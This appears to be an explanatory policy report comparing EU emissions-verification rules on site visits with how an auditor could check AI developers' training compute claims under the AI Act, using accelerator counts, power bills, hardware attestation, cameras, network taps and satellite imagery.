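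Article 43v of the AVR requires a site visit to the supplier. The European Commission defines the site as the places where the supplier manages its monitoring and determines, controls and stores its fuel data. It chose this definition partly so that verifiers wouldn't have to visit storage tanks run by other companies. The site can therefore be an office, much as it is for an airline. But suppliers have no equivalent of Article 34b, so their verifiers can make a virtual visit only in cases of force majeure.

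The conditions for waiving the visit are more generous. A supplier with low emissions qualifies with no further condition on its fuels. A smaller supplier can qualify if it sells only standard commercial fuels, uses default factors, and releases all its fuel to the sectors covered by the system. Larger suppliers can qualify if they already measure the same fuels for energy tax with officially controlled instruments, use default factors, and sell only to the covered sectors. Because the fuels are taxed, the tax authority has its own interest in accurate figures, as a gas company does when its meter serves a factory.

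The competent authority has to approve the waiver unless the supplier has low emissions. If the authority doesn't reply within two months, the waiver counts as approved, but installations have no such right under Article 31. The verifier must always visit in the first year, after two periods without a visit, and after significant changes to the monitoring plan.

### Imported goods

The carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) puts a carbon price on imports such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertilisers. Importers can use the actual emissions of the factory that made the goods, but a verifier must then check the factory's figures. These factories are outside the EU ETS and often far from the verifier's office.

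The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2546* (2025) has applied to these checks since 1 January 2026. It requires a physical visit in the first year and allows a virtual one in the second if all of its conditions are met, unlike in shipping, where meeting one condition is enough. A physical visit must have taken place in the previous reporting period. The verifier must understand the factory, judge that its complexity and risks don't call for a physical visit, and be able to assess everything remotely. The factory and its monitoring plan must not have changed significantly since the last physical visit.

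The list of significant changes includes new production processes, new connections between processes, and changes in the energy supply. The list is broader than the AVR's rule for emissions reports, which covers only changes in the monitoring plan.

The conditions for a waiver are less clear. The European Commission suggests in a recital that the verifier may waive the visit in the second year. But for a waiver, Article 3 also requires a physical visit "during two reporting periods preceding" the current one. The article already requires a visit in the immediately preceding period, so this condition adds something only if it means a visit in both. On that reading, the verifier could make a virtual visit in year 2, but could waive a visit only in year 3, after physical visits in years 1 and 2.

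The article also refers to a physical visit by "a verifier", while the recital refers to "the verifier". A new verifier might therefore be able to rely on its predecessor's visit, if it understands the factory well enough.

The rule is easier for installations that only produce electricity and emit no greenhouse gases in normal operation, such as wind farms. The verifier can waive the visit if there was a physical one in the last five reporting periods. Plants that burn biomass or capture carbon don't qualify.

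In all these cases, the verifier decides without an authority's approval. The Commission attributes this to the "specificities" of the mechanism but does not name them. One is presumably that no EU regulator supervises a steelworks in India or can send inspectors into it. The shorter interval between physical visits may partly make up for this.

Force majeure also permits a virtual visit, but the regulation doesn't require a physical visit as soon as the obstacle disappears. A steelworks in a war zone could have virtual visits for several consecutive years. Once travel is possible again, the verifier has to go in person for the next report, because there was no physical visit in the preceding period. If a physical visit is impossible and the emergency conditions aren't met, the verifier can't complete the verification, and the importer would presumably have to use the official default values.

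The disclosure rules are stricter than the AVR's. The verification report must always give the date of the last physical visit, even after a waiver, and the number of days the verifier spent on site. It must also explain any virtual visit or waiver in detail.

### The schemes side by side

The table shows the main rules, except those for small airlines that use simplified tools. Every scheme accepts force majeure as a ground for a virtual visit, and the table lists any other grounds.

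| Who reports | Default | Most reporting periods in a row without a physical visit | Grounds for a virtual visit | Who decides on a virtual visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU installations | Physical visit | 2, with waivers | Force majeure only | Verifier, with the authority's approval |
| Airlines | Physical visit, usually to an office | 2 | Risk analysis and remote access to all data | Verifier |
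| Ships | Physical visit, usually to an office | 3, on DNV's reading | Understanding of the systems, simple systems or remote access | Verifier |
| Fuel suppliers | Physical visit, often to an office | 2, with waivers | Force majeure only | Verifier, with the authority's approval |
| Foreign factories (CBAM) | Physical visit | 1 | Visit in the previous period, no significant changes, manageable risk and remote access | Verifier |
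| Foreign wind farms and similar (CBAM) | Physical visit | 5, with waivers | Same as for foreign factories | Verifier |

Over twelve years without emergencies or significant changes, a verifier would have to visit a European steelworks in person twelve times, because it is too complex for a waiver. A steelworks abroad would need six physical visits, an airline four, a ship three and a foreign wind farm two. A fuel supplier would need four if it meets the waiver conditions and twelve if it doesn't.

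### Why airlines got this option and factories didn't

The European Commission's one stated reason for treating airlines differently is that they process and record much of their data in automated systems, so a verifier can access it remotely. The Commission doesn't explain in the recitals why installations got no similar option.

Automation can't be the whole explanation, because many factories also record meter readings automatically. The difference in what the verifier has to inspect probably matters more. At an installation, the verifier uses the visit to look for missing emission sources. An airline's emission sources are its aircraft, which aren't in the office where the visit takes place.

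Suppose an airline reports 300,000 tonnes but leaves out two leased aircraft that emitted 16,000 tonnes, which is above its 5% materiality level of 15,000 tonnes. A verifier wouldn't see the missing aircraft by visiting the airline's headquarters, but could find their flights remotely by comparing the report with air traffic records. A factory is harder to check remotely because no outside body keeps a similar record of every boiler in it.

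In the same amendment, the Commission justified the wider waiver for gas-fired installations by citing a similar level of risk, and stressed that the operator has no input into the gas transporter's analyses. It seems to have wanted data from outside the company before relaxing the rules for installations, whereas for airlines it accepted remote access to the company's own systems, with regular physical visits as a safeguard.

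The other schemes don't fit this explanation very well. Fuel suppliers also keep their data in offices but have no standing option for virtual visits. They may need it less because many qualify for a waiver, and the system was so new in 2024 that nobody had experience of verifying their reports. The border mechanism is harder to reconcile with the AVR, because it allows virtual visits to steelworks and cement plants, where the verifier does need to look for missing sources. The Commission's stated aim is to reduce cost and administrative burden. Cost probably explains much of the difference, since sending a verifier to another continent every year is expensive.

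This difference could affect how quickly a verifier finds a forgotten boiler. Suppose a fertiliser plant outside the EU has a physical visit in year 1 and adds a boiler with its own gas connection at the start of year 2. Nobody tells the verifier, which visits virtually that year and doesn't see the boiler. The verifier has to return in person for year 3, so the boiler's 5,000 tonnes are missing from one annual report. At the food factory in the EU, where the verifier could waive the visits in years 2 and 3, the boiler's emissions were missing from two reports. A fertiliser plant in the EU would normally get a physical visit in year 2 because its process emissions rule out most waivers. The verifier could then find the boiler before the operator submitted a report without it.

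## What physical presence adds to a check of a training compute claim

An auditor checking a training compute claim can overlook a server missing from the developer's records as easily as an emissions verifier can overlook a boiler missing from a monitoring plan. Walking through the building gives the auditor a good chance of finding the server. But a boiler's fuel usually passes through a meter that keeps a running total, and computer chips don't normally keep a comparable total of the calculations they have done. A visit to a data center therefore shows much more about what equipment the developer has than about how the developer used it.

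### Why developers report training compute

Regulators use training compute, measured in FLOP, as a rough proxy for a model's capability, partly because a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A recital to the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's official copy of *Article 51* as it stood in July 2026. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, according to recital 112 on the website of the law firm Hannes Snellman.

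Developers have extra duties for models above the compute threshold, such as tracking and reporting serious incidents. A developer whose model is just above the threshold therefore has a reason to underreport its training compute, much as a factory gains from underreporting its emissions.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute by any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. Developers must also keep records of their method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The 30% margin is far wider than the 2% or 5% materiality level for emissions reports, partly because developers may have to make the estimate before training has finished.

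Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, the developer should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including the computation used to generate synthetic training data that isn't public, even data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that help to train the main one.

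The Commission lists its enforcement powers as requesting information, evaluating models, requiring changes and imposing fines. From 2 August 2026, the fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The list doesn't include a power to inspect data centers, although the Commission planned further acts on how it would use its powers.

### The formula and the records behind it

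The Commission describes two approaches to the estimate. In the architecture-based approach, the developer works out the number of operations from the design of the model. In the hardware-based approach, it starts from the machines it used. These are mainly accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) built for the calculations in training and running AI models. The hardware calculation multiplies four terms:

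Training compute = number of accelerators × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations an accelerator can do per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. It is always below 100%, because accelerators spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model on 20,000 accelerators for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation. Each accelerator has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the figure that *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses for Nvidia's H100. The formula gives 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the EU threshold.

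The table lists the records used for each term. Job logs come from the software that assigns work to the machines and show which program ran on which accelerators and when.

| Term | Main records | Who controls them | What a visit can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accelerators | Purchase records, equipment register, cloud invoices | Developer, with copies at the chip seller or cloud company | A count, serial numbers, a search for undeclared halls |
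| Peak speed | Purchase records, manufacturer's specifications, training code | Manufacturer and developer | The type of accelerator, but not the number format it used |
| Utilisation | Job logs, training code, model design | Developer | Very little about the past |
| Time | Job logs, cloud invoices, power bills | Developer, cloud company, electricity supplier | Staff accounts and signs of when equipment arrived |

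How far the auditor can trust these records depends partly on who owns the data center. If the developer rents its accelerators, the cloud company usually bills it by the accelerator-hour. An invoice for 43.2 million accelerator-hours would support the number of accelerators and the time in the example together, since 20,000 accelerators running for 90 days would use exactly that many hours. The cloud company loses money if it bills too few hours, so this evidence resembles a gas supplier's invoice. But the invoice covers only one supplier, and the developer may have rented from another company too.

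If the developer owns the data center, or belongs to the same group as the cloud company, there may be no independent invoice. The auditor can still ask the chip seller how many accelerators it delivered. The power bill also comes from an outside company, but it covers everything on the meter and doesn't show what the machines calculated.

### What an auditor could establish on the floor

Physical presence helps most with verifying the number of accelerators, because the auditor can count them and compare their serial numbers with the register. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn the serial number into the chip, and that an inspector can read it both digitally and physically.

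If an auditor picks 25 servers from the register and finds them all in the building, this supports the claim that the listed machines exist, but it doesn't show whether there are others. To find undeclared machines, the auditor has to pick servers on the floor and look for them in the register.

Suppose the developer in the example left 4,000 accelerators out of the register. At eight accelerators per server, 500 of the building's 3,000 servers would be unregistered. An auditor who picks 25 servers at random on the floor has about a 99% chance of picking at least one of those 500. If the 4,000 accelerators also took part in the training run at the same utilisation, the true figure is 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 6.2 × 10^25. The difference of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to put a separate model over the EU threshold.

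A physical check for undeclared servers only works if the auditor enters the room where they stand. They might be in another hall that the developer left off the floor plan, so the auditor would need to walk around the outside of the building, follow the power and cooling lines, and ask what is behind each locked door. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities, including during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. The best time for such a check is before the data center starts running.

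Counting the extra accelerators doesn't show that they were used to train the model. They may have spent the 90 days running an older model for customers. The network connections provide more evidence, because large training runs need very fast links between accelerators. If the undeclared hall is connected to the main halls by the same kind of links that connect them to each other, its accelerators could have been used in the run. If it has only an ordinary internet connection, they would have had trouble exchanging data fast enough.

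Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a rule under which operators would connect accelerators in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users but couldn't carry training updates efficiently. An inspector could check much of this setup by examining the equipment, without seeing the developer's code. However, cables are easy to move, so the network on the day of a visit may differ from the network during the training run.

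On site, the auditor can confirm the type of accelerator, which rules out a developer reporting the peak speed of an older, slower chip than the one it installed. But a chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of the numbers it processes. Many accelerators do roughly twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trained mostly with 8-bit numbers but used the 16-bit speed in the formula could report about half the true figure. The auditor would find this mistake in the training code, which it can read without visiting the site.

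An auditor can learn about the building by interviewing staff at the site. Technicians who install and repair servers know when the racks arrived and whether there is another hall. Baker and colleagues include construction, maintenance and security staff among those who would know about undeclared computing equipment. To learn about undeclared work on known equipment, the auditor would need to ask the researchers and engineers who did the work or altered other computing jobs to hide it. They may work in another city, so the auditor would have to visit their offices or speak to them by video.

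Large projects are hard to keep secret because so many people work on them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, though the numbers aren't fully comparable. A developer could still limit knowledge of the undeclared part to a small, loyal group. There may also be fewer people to ask as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

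### What the machines did months earlier

An accelerator that trained a model from January to March looks the same in July as one that stood idle. Its memory has since held other data, and the developer has probably updated its software. The auditor can measure the machines' utilisation for a day, but the code running that day is unlikely to be the code that trained the model.

Suppose the developer in the example declared every accelerator but reported 40% utilisation when the run achieved 50%. The true figure would then be 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This error is slightly larger than the one from leaving out 4,000 accelerators, but an auditor who counted every machine in the building would not detect it, because the count would match the declared 20,000.

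Neither figure is implausible enough to arouse suspicion. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software, and that training runs commonly reach around 50%. A count of accelerators is therefore better for setting an upper limit on compute than for confirming an estimate. At 100% utilisation, 20,000 accelerators would do 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, so the true figure for that site must be lower.

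For a small site, the upper limit can be enough. A data center with 1,000 accelerators of this type could do at most 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, so an auditor who has established that it never had more than 1,000 can rule out a 10^25 FLOP run there in that time without looking at job logs. Scher and Thiergart use the same idea to narrow down the places inspectors would need to monitor.

The auditor has to estimate past utilisation from the amount of calculation the model required. As a rule of thumb, training a common type of language model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20.7 trillion tokens would need 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the report. If the developer trained it on 26 trillion tokens, it would need 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The auditor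 can therefore test the utilisation figure if it knows the model's size and the amount of training data, but it can't learn either by looking at servers.

The developer's own measurements of how busy the chips were can also mislead. Accelerators often repeat a calculation during training because this is quicker or takes less memory than storing the result. Engineers call the share of peak speed that includes these repeats "hardware FLOP utilisation" and the share without them "model FLOP utilisation". The European Commission lets developers leave out these repeats, so the formula should use model FLOP utilisation. An honest developer that used the hardware figure would report too much compute.

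The EU rules add another difficulty because whether a calculation counts toward training compute depends on its purpose. The same rack might generate synthetic data, which counts, and later run safety tests, which don't. An auditor standing beside the rack couldn't tell which it was doing without access to the software.

Work at other sites is just as hard to see. Suppose another developer trains a model on 3,000 accelerators of the same type, again for 90 days at 40% utilisation. It reports 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Before training, it also used 5,000 rented accelerators in another country for 30 days at 20% utilisation to generate private synthetic data. That adds 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. An auditor who visits the training site will find the reported 3,000 accelerators and no reason to doubt the figure. The invoice for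 the rented accelerators would be better evidence of the unreported compute than anything at the training site.

Equipment can also arrive or leave between the training run and the visit. If the developer in the main example leased its 4,000 undeclared accelerators and returned them in April, a count in July would match its declaration. The auditor would then depend on lease contracts, delivery notes and staff's memories, as a verifier does for a rented boiler that has left the plant.

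### Checking the claim against metered power

Electricity use is the main physical quantity with a running total that goes back to the training run. To compare that total with the claim, the auditor needs to know how much power each accelerator drew on average. Suppose it was 1.2 kilowatts, including the accelerator's share of the server, network and cooling, and that the meter covered nothing else. A real auditor would have to establish the power figure for the particular site.

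Under that assumption, 20,000 accelerators use 24 megawatts, or 51.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over 90 days. The table compares this with the two errors. For the higher utilisation, the assumed 5% increase in power use from better software is also only an illustration.

| Case | Training compute (FLOP) | Electricity over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| As reported: 20,000 accelerators at 40% | 6.2 × 10^25 | 51.8 GWh |
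| Another 4,000 undeclared accelerators | 7.5 × 10^25 | 62.2 GWh |
| 50% utilisation instead of 40% | 7.8 × 10^25 | 54.4 GWh |

The undeclared accelerators add 20% to the electricity bill, which the developer would have to explain, perhaps by claiming that each accelerator drew 1.44 kilowatts instead of 1.2 or that other equipment was on the same meter. The higher utilisation adds only 2.6 GWh. An honest developer whose accelerators drew 1.3 kilowatts instead of 1.2 would use 56.2 GWh, more than a developer that understated its utilisation but whose accelerators drew 1.2. A verifier could therefore detect undeclared accelerators from the electricity bill, but probably not understated utilisation.

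Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred from energy data. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, expect a reasonably accurate energy figure to give a reasonable approximation of a facility's FLOP, though they warn that coarse measurements may detect only large violations. Baker and colleagues are more sceptical because a chip's power depends on its clock speed, temperature and number format, and on how often it fetches data from memory. Two programs can therefore draw the same power while doing very different amounts of useful work. The example supports the sceptical view for utilisation, but energy is still a fair check on the number of machines.

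A visit can improve the energy check considerably. The auditor could measure a sample of racks during a known job, replace the assumed 1.2 kilowatts with the measured figure, and check which equipment each meter covers. Baker and colleagues say inspectors may need to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest comparing the metered power with the cooling equipment and the heat it removes. If a data center has cooling for 40 megawatts but reports a load of 24, the auditor should at least ask why, although the owner may simply have left room to expand.

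Finer measurements cost more. A few standard meters can cover a whole data center, but their readings include cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, which the auditor must subtract. Measuring each accelerator separately may require changes to the server design. Neither option helps with a run that ended before anyone installed the meters.

Even a perfect record of how long each machine was on leaves room for a large error. Baker and colleagues propose estimating how many accelerator-hours the declared work needed by dividing the declared computation by the best speed the machines could realistically have achieved. In the example, the developer had 43.2 million accelerator-hours available. If the auditor takes 50% as the best realistic utilisation, the declared 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have needed only 34.6 million of them. The developer could have used the other 8.6 million for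 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work, such as training a second model above the EU threshold.

The developer may have done nothing wrong. If it really achieved only 40%, the declared run took all 43.2 million hours. Baker and colleagues recognise this risk of false alarms and suggest that the verifier could use a realistic top speed rather than a theoretical one, or help the developer reach it. A company might accept such help more readily than a rival state, which could see it as espionage.

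### What inspectors would do under published proposals

Most published designs combine visits with a new record of what the chips did. In an influential early design by Shavit, software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of part of the model in its memory, together with a digital fingerprint that the owner couldn't alter without detection. The owner would keep a record of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, or have them sent to a neutral site, to check their serial numbers, collect the fingerprints and look for signs of tampering. They would then test whether the training runs in the owner's records could have produced the snapshots.

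With such a log, the inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of counting everything. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips, uses 20,000 of them for a forbidden run, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. After 30 days, a chip in the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one snapshot. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 19% chance of containing evidence, and under a simplified version of Shavit's formula, checking 11 chips is enough for a 90% chance of finding some. Without the log, the inspector might learn nothing about the run even after examining all 100,000 chips.

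Shavit also estimated that in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, detecting training runs of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate depends on first solving several problems. The chips are also used for work such as climate modelling, which Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish from training an AI model, and many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

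Wasil and colleagues give a longer list of tasks to inspectors, who would compare chip identifiers with the declared inventory, read activity logs, check the total computing power against any agreed limit, look for tampering and examine records of large training runs. Visits could be regular or at short notice, and inspectors could stay at some sites permanently. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed 18 inspections a year to count missiles and warheads. But they think data center inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect forbidden training runs, and they list hidden hardware and doctored logs as ways to evade an inspection.

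Counting chips requires much less preparation. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin almost immediately if governments gave them access. Countries would report where their chips are, inspectors would confirm that a random sample of them is there, and security cameras would show whether any leave later. They see such access as a substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet, and estimate that secure location tracking on the chips themselves is at least two years away.

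This would establish where the declared chips are, but checking a training compute claim requires more. To check past work, Scher and Thiergart propose using registers of what each chip did and repeating part of that work on computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose a similar check, in which the verifier reruns random segments of a training run and compares the results with the developer's. A dishonest developer might invent results that pass this test, so the verifier would need further checks. Once the developer has handed over the necessary data and code, the verifier can rerun the segments far from the original data center.

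Baker and colleagues treat inspections for undeclared data centers as a supplement to stronger methods, because a determined state could hide the building or spread the work over many small sites. They rely more on records from the chips, separate sensors and people willing to report violations. But some of those methods need someone on site, for example to inspect the seals on a power meter. Inspectors might then spend more time checking measuring equipment than counting accelerators, which would make their work closer to an emissions verifier's.

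### A company's report and a hostile state

These proposals mostly address a harder problem than checking a company's report under the AI Act. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state may spend billions of dollars on evading the rules, and they aim to make a forbidden run more than a hundred times slower or far more costly. They expect a state under that kind of scrutiny to spread secret training over many small or medium-sized sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. A chip count at the largest data center would then show nothing unusual.

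Many documents also stop being independent evidence when the suspect is a state, because it may control the electricity company, the cloud provider and the customs office. Baker and colleagues consider whether a chip manufacturer might misstate a chip's speed to help its own government. Shavit adds that a government could make several companies each contribute a small share of their chips to the same run, so that each contribution looks minor. Inspectors would then have more reason to insist on seeing the machines themselves, though they would also need to be warier of what their hosts showed them.

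A company is less able to deceive, because its chip seller, cloud provider and electricity supplier keep their own records, its employees can report it, and it risks a fine if a regulator finds its own records false. Shavit similarly distinguishes oversight within a country, where regulators can require companies to keep records and punish violations, from oversight between countries. Scher and Thiergart list domestic regulation and less capable adversaries as subjects for further research, so the published designs may well be more elaborate than an audit of an ordinary company needs.

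For a company that reports honestly, the most likely problems are mistakes such as an outdated register, the wrong number format or a forgotten batch of synthetic data. A site visit makes only the outdated register easier to find. The EU's 30% margin further reduces the value of a visit. It allows an error of about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP on the reported 6.2 × 10^25, which is more than either the 4,000 undeclared accelerators or the understated utilisation adds. The margin is for genuine uncertainty and doesn't permit a developer to leave out machines it knows about. But if the auditor only has to decide whether the estimate is accurate enough, either error would pass.

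It is unclear whether anyone has inspected a data center to check a training compute claim. The four proposals describe what inspectors could do, and Baker and colleagues list pilot programmes, including voluntary ones with companies, as part of the work still needed. The UK AI Security Institute has taken part in a related pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology. The pilot tested a way to run confidential safety evaluations of AI models, not a way to establish how much computation went into training them.

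## When a compute auditor would need to attend in person

The EU's emissions rules let a verifier skip a site visit only if it has good evidence from elsewhere. A compute auditor could draw on camera footage, access logs, network monitoring devices, satellite images, and signed reports from the chips. This evidence is better for showing that little has changed since the last visit than for replacing the first visit.

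### Signed reports from the hardware

Some accelerators can produce signed reports about their own identity and software. This is remote attestation, which *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes as a way to verify claims about a distant system "without being physically present".

The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip at the factory. When the machine starts, its hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software it loads. The auditor sends the machine a random number, and the machine returns a report that contains the number and the fingerprint, signed with a key derived from the secret. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old report.

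*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the report from an Nvidia GPU identifies the chip's firmware and driver. To learn which software the developer started, the auditor also needs a report from the machine's main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that combines both reports.

If 20,000 different accelerators return valid reports, the auditor has good evidence that at least 20,000 genuine chips exist, and it could repeat this check weekly without travelling. But as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out, the manufacturer's attestation doesn't show where a chip is, so some of the chips could be in another building. The auditor also can't request reports from chips it doesn't know about, such as the 4,000 accelerators missing from the register in the earlier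 example.

Attestation is also weak evidence of how much a chip has calculated. The fingerprint identifies the software at launch, but the same software could run for 30 days or 90. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report the amount of computation and which accelerators worked together, but it lists tamper resistance and privacy among the open problems. Baker and colleagues propose certificates that would link a finished model to its code and data, and a limited version exists. To make the record complete, the chips would also have to stop the owner from omitting the certificate for a run it wanted to hide.

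Every attestation scheme has a part that the auditor has to trust. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), this part holds the data that go into the report, so an owner that broke into it could presumably produce a false report with a valid signature. *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest to the properties of large models. It treats the Intel processor and the Nvidia GPU as trusted and excludes physical attacks, such as swapping one GPU for another. This is a large exclusion when the auditor suspects the owner of the building, who has physical access to the hardware.

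Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite Intel's 2024 count of 55 vulnerabilities in its own security technologies and those of its rival AMD. Unless the security features are tamper-proof, they say, inspectors would have to examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. Even the most automated remote evidence would therefore require some site visits.

### Cameras and access logs

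*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. A tamper-evident camera shows whether someone has opened or altered it. An auditor who counted the servers in January could use the footage to confirm that nobody had carried racks in or out since.

Access logs make the footage easier to use. If the log shows that 20 contractors entered one hall on three nights in April, the auditor knows which hours to watch. The log records whose badge opened the door, but not who carried it or what they brought with them.

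Someone the auditor trusts has to walk through the building, choose where the cameras go and later examine the seals. A camera at the main entrance won't show a delivery through a side door. If the developer chooses the positions, the auditor has the same problem as a verifier on a virtual visit, where the operator controls the camera. Baker and colleagues compare such cameras with the ones used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspectors check on site.

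Data centers already have security cameras, so much of the extra work would be making the footage trustworthy to outsiders. Aarne says much of the technology exists, but only as a patchwork without precise standards, and that governments can't require it until someone writes those standards.

### Devices that monitor the network

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how an auditor could use taps without seeing the developer's data. The paper is meant for agreements between rival states.

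In this design, the tap fingerprints the traffic and sends the auditor only the fingerprints. The developer keeps the data and a list of what each stretch of traffic was for. Months later, the auditor can pick some stretches at random. The developer must then load the matching data into an isolated group of computers in its own building. These computers check the data against the fingerprints and repeat the calculation. By default, the auditor learns little more than whether the sample passed.

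This would address the main weakness of a visit, because fingerprints made in January still exist in July. But it fails if traffic can avoid the tap, or if the tap is on the wrong cable and produces valid fingerprints of the wrong traffic. Cankaya therefore treats physical security as a prerequisite, including inspections to confirm that the devices are wired and installed correctly. The design requires constant monitoring of the cabling and the building's perimeter, and random inspections of other parts. Some parts are deliberately simple. For example, one type of optical splitter, which copies a light signal, is just fused glass fibres that either side can examine under a microscope.

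Training is harder to monitor than serving customers. A few hundred accelerators can serve customers as a closed group, so a tap at the edge of the group can record the text that goes in and out. In a large training run, thousands of accelerators exchange data with each other, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or handle the much faster links inside it. Cankaya lists as open questions whether tapping those links is practical and how to install the taps securely and power them. Baker and colleagues think the strongest taps would require changes to the hardware next to the chips.

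Simple sensors would be easier to add, but the auditor would need one for every chip to keep the error small. An auditor checking a claim this year can't count on any of this equipment being in place.

### Satellite images

An auditor can buy satellite images without the developer's cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares such images with what companies announced. On 21 April 2025, the data center company Khazna reported that the steel structures of its planned 100-megawatt site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, were complete. In an image from 3 April, part of the foundation was still missing, and the steel frame seemed to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but the images would have given an auditor a reason to ask.

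Images can also show substations, generators and cooling equipment. Photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, while the Federation reports that the company had permits for 15. The Federation says satellite images could have served the same purpose.

The number of accelerators is much harder to estimate. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from its visible cooling equipment, and its estimates for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts. At the 1.2 kilowatts per accelerator assumed earlier, that is 167,000 to 417,000 accelerators, so an extra 4,000 would make no visible difference.

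Satellite images can't show chips or racks under a roof, and a finished building looks much the same from outside whether its machines are busy or idle. Images taken during construction are more useful because they may show the planned rows of racks or a hall that the developer left off its floor plan. The Federation's method also works best for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The 24-megawatt data center in the earlier example might look like any other industrial building.

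### Three invented data centers

This exercise applies the EU's emissions rules to three invented data centers, although no law does so. At each one, an auditor checks a yearly report on training compute against an approved plan, which lists the accelerators, their connections and the method for estimating the compute. As under the AVR, the auditor must visit in its first year auditing the site, after two years without a visit, and whenever the plan changes significantly.

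The new site has 20,000 accelerators and the auditor has never checked it, so the auditor has to visit. Remote evidence can't replace this visit because the auditor doesn't yet know whether the list of chips is complete, which equipment the electricity meter covers or where the cameras should go. During the visit, the auditor can also measure how much power a few racks use on a known job, which will make later electricity bills more informative.

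The expanded site began the year with 10,000 accelerators and, according to the developer, added another 10,000 on 1 July. This is a significant change, so the auditor has to visit this site too. In October, the auditor counts 20,000 accelerators, as expected, but the count would be the same if the new machines had started work on 1 April. If they had spent those extra 91 days on training at 40% utilisation, the report would leave out 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the EU threshold. Delivery notes, access logs and electricity bills are better evidence of the start date.

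The rule on changes also depends on the developer reporting them. If the developer didn't update the plan, nothing would trigger a visit, just as nothing did when the food factory forgot to list its boiler. Remote evidence could help a lot here. Another 10,000 accelerators would draw about 12 megawatts and roughly double the site's electricity bill, and the auditor could visit as soon as it noticed the increase.

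The difficult case is a site that still has the same 10,000 accelerators, connections and plan as when the auditor visited in year 1. The three-year rule would let the auditor skip visits in years 2 and 3, but only if there were a ground for waiving them. For gas-fired installations, that ground is a regulated meter combined with conversion factors from outside the company, but there is no such meter for utilisation.

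A cloud bill is a limited substitute because it confirms accelerator-hours but not utilisation. Suppose the developer rents the whole site from an independent cloud company and reports a 30-day training run at 35% utilisation. The bill confirms the 7.2 million accelerator-hours, and at the same peak speed as before, the total is 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. If the run actually reached 45%, the total was 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold, but the bill would be the same.

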